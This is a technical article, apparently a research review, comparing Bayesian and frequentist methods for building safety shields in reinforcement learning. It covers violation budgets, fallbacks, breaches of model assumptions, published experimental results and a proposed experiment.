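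Theta and delta must add up to less than 0.01% for us to expect fewer than one violation in 10,000 episodes. Reducing theta takes many more trials than reducing delta. For one action with no observed violations and data that is checked only once, 59 trials are enough when theta and delta are both 5%. Lowering only delta to 0.005% raises this to 194 trials, while lowering only theta to 0.005% raises it to about 60,000.

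### Updating the shield during an episode

Heck and colleagues also prove that updating their shield after every step can allow an unsafe policy, even if each version of the shield is safe. If the robot lands on the left and proposes to step off, the updated shield allows it, because stepping off only on the left has a total risk of 50%. If the robot lands on the right, the same calculation allows it to step off there, so it can step off wherever it lands. A shield fixed at the start of the episode has to account for both sides at once.

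With a violation budget, the program can update its model during an episode, as long as the agent keeps its remaining budget. If every set contains the truth, the expected budget after each step is at most the current budget, so the total risk is still at most theta. Narrower sets can lower the worst-case risk of the safest policy, which leaves the agent more budget to use.

Resetting the budget to theta at every update would break the guarantee. With a theta of 5% and nine resets, the total risk could reach about 40%. If the program replaces a set with one that extends beyond it, the lowest worst-case risk may rise above the remaining budget and leave no permitted action. The program can avoid this by intersecting the two sets.

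### The Bayesian version

A shield built from a posterior has a similar bound, but it holds on average over the prior. If the program computes a credible set at the start of each episode, the probability of a violation in the next episode, given the data so far, is at most 9.75%, however the agent collected the data. Expected violations are at most 975, and the count stays at or below about 1,024 with probability 95%. That 95% accounts for both the draw of the environment from the prior and chance during the run.

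A shield does better if it keeps the posterior mean of the whole episode's risk at or below theta. Its expected number of violations is then at most 500, with a 95% limit of 536.

These limits can fail in a single fixed environment, especially early in a run. For example, suppose an agent tries an action once per episode, and the action's true failure probability is 20%. With the Beta(1, 99) prior and theta at 5%, the posterior-mean shield typically permits about 30 tries and six failures before it blocks the action. At a true risk of 5%, 30 tries would cause 1.5 failures on average.

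If the prior is a list of separate environments, a guarantee on average over the prior also implies one for each environment on the list, because an event can be at most 1/w times as probable in an environment with prior weight w as it is on average. If w is 1%, the posterior-mean shield has at most about 573 violations in that environment with probability 95%. No such limit follows if the prior is continuous, since every exact environment then has weight zero, or if the prior leaves out the true environment.

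### Exploration and fallbacks

The bounds apply only to actions that the shield permits. Brorholt and colleagues' agent picks at random from all actions on 5% of steps, and the bounds don't cover those steps. If the shield blocks one action in four, a 100-step episode has about a 72% chance of including at least one blocked action. Limiting random choices to permitted actions made no significant difference to rewards in some tasks, but in two it kept the agent from finding better routes.

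Exploration can instead count against Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' violation budget if the designer submits the exploratory mixture of actions as a single choice. If one of the four actions is untried and might be fatal, the agent picks it with probability 1.25% at each step. Each step then uses up to 1.25 percentage points of the budget, so a 5% budget lasts four steps even if everything else is safe.

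Fallbacks are a larger gap, because they permit actions that fail the test. In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft task, the shield used its fallback most of the time, and the final policies had a violation probability of 8.3%, although theta was 5%. In all their tasks, the pessimistic shields relied mainly on the fallback until the first model update, after 1,000 episodes. If a run of 10,000 episodes began with the same reliance on the fallback, the limit on expected violations would rise from 1,000 to 1,900, even if a budget shield covered the remaining 9,000 episodes.

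A fallback can have its own guarantee. If the safest policy has a worst-case risk of 12% at the start of an episode, the program can set that episode's budget to 12%. The sum of the budgets then replaces K · theta in the bound, so the operator can see how much the early episodes add.

### Assumptions that both schools share

The discussion so far has assumed that the set contains the true environment, which is possible only if the environment is a single fixed MDP. Bayesian and frequentist methods both assume that it is, and this assumption can fail in several ways.

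The dynamics may change. Suppose a robot has slipped 20 times in 2,000 runs along a dry ledge. Then the ledge freezes, and the slip probability rises from 1% to 10%. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible bound stays below 5% for about another 1,200 runs, in which the robot slips about 120 times. The confidence sequence from the uniform mixture is wider, so its upper bound passes 5% sooner, after about 750 runs and 75 slips.

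The state may leave out something important, such as the robot's speed. Suppose that early in training the robot reaches the ledge slowly 90% of the time, with a 1% chance of slipping, and fast the other 10% of the time, with a 20% chance of slipping. The overall rate is 2.9%, so a shield with theta at 5% permits the crossing. The robot then learns that hurrying earns more reward and always arrives fast, which raises the risk to 20%. More data from early training would only have made the 2.9% estimate more precise.

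The safety labels may be wrong. If a camera misses one fall in five and records it as a safe crossing, a true fall rate of 5% appears as 4%. Confidence intervals and posteriors both converge on 4%, and a shield with theta at 4.5% permits the action.

An abstraction, which merges several states into one, may be unsound. The robust shield's proof requires merged states to have the same safety-relevant transition probabilities. This requirement fails if a grid square covers both the safe inner half of a ledge and its crumbling edge.

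Merging can also make the data look more informative than they are. If the robot tends to stay on the same half, 200 clean steps may come from only ten crossings. In the extreme case, where all the steps in a crossing share one outcome, the steps count as only ten trials, and the Clopper-Pearson bound should be 26% instead of 1.49%. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives a counterexample in which samples that an agent collects online under an abstraction are not independent, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply. For abstractions that merge only similar states, the paper restores guarantees by using inequalities for weakly dependent data. If the transition probabilities of merged states differ by at most e, a shield's designer can use such an inequality and widen each interval by e.

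### Detecting and absorbing a breach

On the frozen ledge, the intersection of the sets in the confidence sequence becomes empty after about 700 runs and 70 slips, which reveals the change. Until then, the intersected upper bound stays near its dry-weather value of about 2.2%, so the shield keeps allowing the crossing.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* proves that if the prior intervals allow at least one valid probability distribution, linearly updated intervals do too. The designer therefore can't rely on the intervals becoming inconsistent as a warning that something may have changed, and has to record conflicts between the intervals and the data separately.

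A frequentist can also adapt to change by discarding old data. If the program uses only the last 100 runs, two slips are enough to push the one-look 95% bound above 5%, and on ice two slips take about 20 runs. But on the dry ledge, 26% of 100-run windows contain at least two slips, so the shield would often block a harmless crossing.

A Bayesian can instead add the possible breach to the model, for example as a small chance per run that the slip probability changes, or as an unobserved speed. The posterior can then respond to a few slips in quick succession without discarding everything learned before. But the response depends on the prior for the change, and there may be little data to support that prior. The designer also has to anticipate the breach, as a frequentist does when choosing a margin e.

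The bound for a whole run is a more general check. With theta at 5%, the probability of more than 62 violations in the first 1,000 episodes is below 5% if the sets are correct and the other assumptions hold. A higher count is evidence that the sets or another assumption is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The same limit applies to the posterior-mean shield, on average over the prior.

This count leaves out falls that the camera misses. The recorded data look the same as data from a ledge with a 4% fall rate and a perfect camera, so neither Bayesian nor frequentist methods can detect the error from the data alone. The designer needs outside evidence, such as a manual review of some crossings. If the review shows that the camera misses at most 20% of falls, dividing the upper bound on the fall probability by 0.8 corrects for the missed falls.

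## What happens when both kinds of shield are run on the same tasks?

A shield's intervals influence which data the agent collects, so a designer can't predict the number of accidents from the intervals' coverage alone. Brorholt and colleagues compared several kinds of interval inside their learning loop, where the graph was known and the shield was recomputed every 1,000 episodes. The agent used Q-learning with a penalty for violations. They tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times.

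One shield used a Bayesian point estimate, the mode of the posterior, with a prior weight w of 10 for each outcome. Two more used linearly updating intervals with a strength of 5 to 10, one pessimistically and the other optimistically. Another two used Hoeffding intervals in the same two ways, with a total delta of 0.1. For comparison, the team also trained an agent without a shield and one with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities. Theta was 5%, and the shields looked 100 steps ahead by default.

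The default was the pessimistic shield with linearly updating intervals. Averaged over 100 runs, its final policies had these results:

| Task | States | Source of danger | Reward | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | A predator, with slips towards it more likely at close range | 5.27 | 4.4% |
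| Sinkholes | 400 | Holes, with slips in random directions | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | 202 | A possible slip at every step of the more rewarding road | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | A gravity well close to the checkpoints | 8.27 | 4.0% |

A model checker calculated the violation probabilities from the true MDP, so they contain no sampling error from test episodes. In the gravity task, the unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35 but had a violation probability of 99.2%. The oracle shield lowered the violation probability to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. With the learned shield, the agent was about as safe as with the oracle but earned less than half the reward. During training, agents with learned shields committed about as many violations as those with the oracle in most tasks.

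### Why the Hoeffding intervals stayed too wide

In every task except aircraft, most of the shields could usually find an action that passed the 5% test after only one or two updates. The exception was the pessimistic Hoeffding shield, whose intervals sometimes never became precise enough. In the aircraft task, all the learned models improved slowly because the other plane's random movements take more data to learn.

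The earlier example with 4,800 transitions and a total delta of 0.1 shows how much data Hoeffding intervals need. Suppose the agent has never seen a particular failure. These are the numbers of visits after which the upper bound on its probability falls to 5%:

| Interval | Visits without a failure |
|---|---|
| Linearly updating, strength 5 | 95 |
| Linearly updating, strength 10 | 190 |
| Clopper-Pearson, checked once | 224 |
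| Confidence sequence from the uniform mixture | 323 |
| Hoeffding, checked once | 2,295 |

Most of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not from the frequentist guarantee. The Clopper-Pearson intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used would have been a closer match for linearly updating intervals. With a better bound than Hoeffding's, even a guarantee for the whole run would have needed only about a seventh as many visits.

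### A point estimate that hardly left the start

Brorholt and colleagues mapped which states the agent visited in the antlion task during one run of 10,000 episodes per method. With either kind of pessimistic interval, the agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths, but with the point estimate it almost never left the area around the start. A single run may not be representative, but the point estimate's average reward over 100 runs was also low.

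This is surprising, since a point estimate has no margin for error and should be less cautious than a pessimistic interval. The prior weight is a likely explanation. If an action has two possible next states and the agent has tried it 200 times without a slip, a w of 10 adds nine imaginary visits to each next state, which makes the estimated slip probability 9/218, or 4.1%. The upper end of a linearly updating interval with a strength of 10 is only slightly more cautious, at 4.8%. Near the predator, an estimate like this applies at successive steps, so the calculated risk of any path soon exceeds 5%.

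The maximum-likelihood shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which used an unsmoothed point estimate, had the opposite problem. So whether a point estimate makes a shield too permissive or too cautious depends heavily on the prior. Brorholt and colleagues left varying the priors to future research.

### How caution can keep an agent on a risky route

Pessimistic shields did not always lead to safer policies than optimistic ones. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Less explored routes had wide intervals, which made them look more dangerous, so the shield forced the agent to stay on the route it knew.

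Suppose two routes have true risks of 8% and 4%. By the first update, the agent has taken the 8% route 1,000 times, with 80 accidents, and the 4% route 20 times, with one accident. Linearly updating intervals that start at [0, 1] with a strength of 10 give these bounds:

| Route | True risk | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| Unfamiliar | 4% | 3.3% | 36.7% |

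With theta at 5%, neither route passes the pessimistic test. The fallback then permits only actions within one percentage point of the lowest upper bound, so the agent has to take the familiar route, which is twice as dangerous as the other. An optimistic shield compares the lower bounds with theta, so it blocks the familiar route and permits the other.

Random exploration corrects the mistake very slowly. If the agent chooses a route once per episode from four actions, and 5% of its choices are random, it will try the unfamiliar route about 110 more times in the next 9,000 episodes. The unfamiliar route's upper bound will then be about 10.9%, compared with 8.1% for the familiar one, so the shield will still block it. A frequentist confidence interval would cause the same problem as a Bayesian interval, because both are wide where data are scarce.

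When the agent took no random actions outside the shield, it tended to settle on the first acceptable route, so it earned less reward in the antlion and gravity tasks.

Update timing also had large effects. When the default shield was updated every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the violation probability rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task and from 4.0% to 9.7% in the antlion task, where the average reward also fell from 6.06 to −10.74. In the gravity task, frequent updates made the agent very cautious. Its violation probability fell from 8.2% to zero, and its average reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. One possible reason is that before the first update from data, nearly every action looks equally dangerous, so the fallback permits most of them. A longer delay gives the agent more time to find a good route before the shield restricts it.

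### What the comparison can decide

The study used 100 repetitions and exact violation probabilities, so it is good evidence about how these particular shields behave in small environments. But it is only weak evidence about Bayesian and frequentist guarantees, because none of the shields had the guarantee normally associated with its method.

The Hoeffding intervals are valid for a number of visits fixed in advance, but the program reused them at every update. A run of 10,000 episodes has nine updates based on data. If each has up to a 10% chance of error, the union bound guarantees only a 10% chance that all nine are correct, and that is before accounting for random visit counts. The paper's formula also centres the intervals on the smoothed point estimate, which can invalidate the stated confidence, as in the offline shielding experiments. Hoeffding intervals are usually wide, so the real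 error rate may be low, but the study didn't measure it.

On the Bayesian side, neither the point estimate nor the linearly updating intervals form a credible set, so the results can't show whether the guarantees of credible sets hold.

The violation counts during training also include accidents from the 5% of steps that ignored the shield. The figures for final policies avoid this problem, but they are averages over runs. An average of 4% in the gravity task could mean that every run produced a policy with a 4% risk, which would satisfy a theta of 5%, or that four runs produced policies that always crash and 96 produced policies that never do. The difference matters to someone who will deploy the policy from a single run.

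### Many environments instead of one

Schnitzer and colleagues also ran Bayesian and frequentist methods on the same tasks, but they used them to learn policies for a population of environments. In five of their six benchmarks, they sampled 600 environments, half for training and half for certification, and collected up to a million trajectories in each. They compared four ways of learning a model from the training data: linearly updating intervals, a point estimate with a uniform prior, the intervals from UCRL2, and frequentist intervals based on the Wilson score, a refinement of the normal approximation. For each method, they merged the intervals from all the training environments and computed a policy for the worst case.

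The paper describes linearly updating intervals as tighter in practice. It plots the learning curves of all four methods, but its table of certified results includes only the best method's result for each benchmark, without identifying the method. Tightness alone is also a poor measure of quality, because linearly updating intervals shrink faster than the sampling error.

The Wilson intervals also have a weakness, because the normal approximation is poor for rare outcomes at very strict error levels. In the earlier example with 4,800 transitions, each interval may miss the true probability at most 0.002% of the time. If the agent sees an outcome once in 1,000 tries, the paper's formula gives a lower bound of about 0.0013%. But an outcome with a true probability just below this bound would occur at least once in about 1.3% of data sets of that size, and the interval would miss that probability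 each time. This error is on the safe side when the outcome is an accident, because it overstates the lowest possible risk, but when a rare outcome rescues the agent, the error makes the worst case look better than it is.

The 2.7% limit certified for the drone task also applied to the other four benchmarks with 300 certification environments. When tested on 1,000 new environments per benchmark, the policies fell below their guaranteed performance in 0.2% to 0.5% of them. This is about what one would expect, because a new environment has about a 1 in 301 chance (0.33%) of being worse than all 300 certification environments.

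This is a useful way to test a guarantee, because it compares a stated limit with failures in environments that the program hasn't used. However, the new environments came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the test checks an average over that distribution. A policy could pass while doing badly in every environment of some rare kind.

### The experiment that is missing

Neither study counted how often a learned set fails to contain the true probabilities of one fixed environment during a run. Brorholt and colleagues measured the average distance between the learned and true probabilities after each update, so checking whether each interval contains the true value would have taken only one more comparison per transition.

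A decisive experiment could use twenty environments with the same graph and different fixed probabilities, half of them typical under the prior and half unlikely. Each should contain a rewarding action whose true risk is slightly above theta, for example 6% when theta is 5%, because a small error in the set is most likely to change the shield's decision there. A separate batch of environments drawn from the prior would test whether the Bayesian guarantee holds when its assumption about the prior is correct.

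The shields should differ only in how they compute the set, with the same recursion, fallback, exploration and update schedule. Five methods would cover the main options:

- linearly updating intervals
- a credible set
- Clopper-Pearson intervals recomputed at each update
- a confidence sequence
- the set that compares posterior with prior density, using the same prior as the credible set

Apart from the linearly updating intervals, which have no delta, all of them should use the same total delta.

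The experiment needs two stages because a shield affects the data it learns from. In the first, every method is applied to the same recorded runs, so any difference in coverage comes from the method. In the second, each shield controls its own agent, which tests whether better coverage leads to fewer accidents. For every run, the program would record whether any set missed the true model, whether the shield ever passed an action with a true risk above theta, and how much reward the agent earned. It would also count violations separately for actions that passed the test, fallback actions and random exploration.

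One hundred runs per environment would be too few. Ten or more misses in 100 runs would be surprising for a method with a true miss rate of 5%, because the probability is about 3%. But a method with twice that miss rate would reach ten only about 55% of the time, so the test would often fail to detect the higher rate. With 1,000 runs, the test would almost certainly detect a doubled miss rate, but the five methods and twenty environments would then need 100,000 runs per stage. In the second stage, that is roughly ten times as many training runs as Brorholt and colleagues needed, if each of their configurations covered all five tasks.

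For a single probability, as in the example with the Beta(1, 99) prior, theory already predicts how often a credible bound will be too low. It is harder to calculate how often such errors lead to accidents in a full MDP, because pessimism about other transitions may compensate for them and the shield affects which errors the agent discovers.

If credible sets or linearly updating intervals caused no more excess risk than confidence sequences, even in environments the prior treats as unlikely, a designer of similar systems could reasonably prefer these methods for their extra reward. If they caused more accidents in those environments, the experiment would show how much safety the frequentist guarantee adds and how much it reduces reward.
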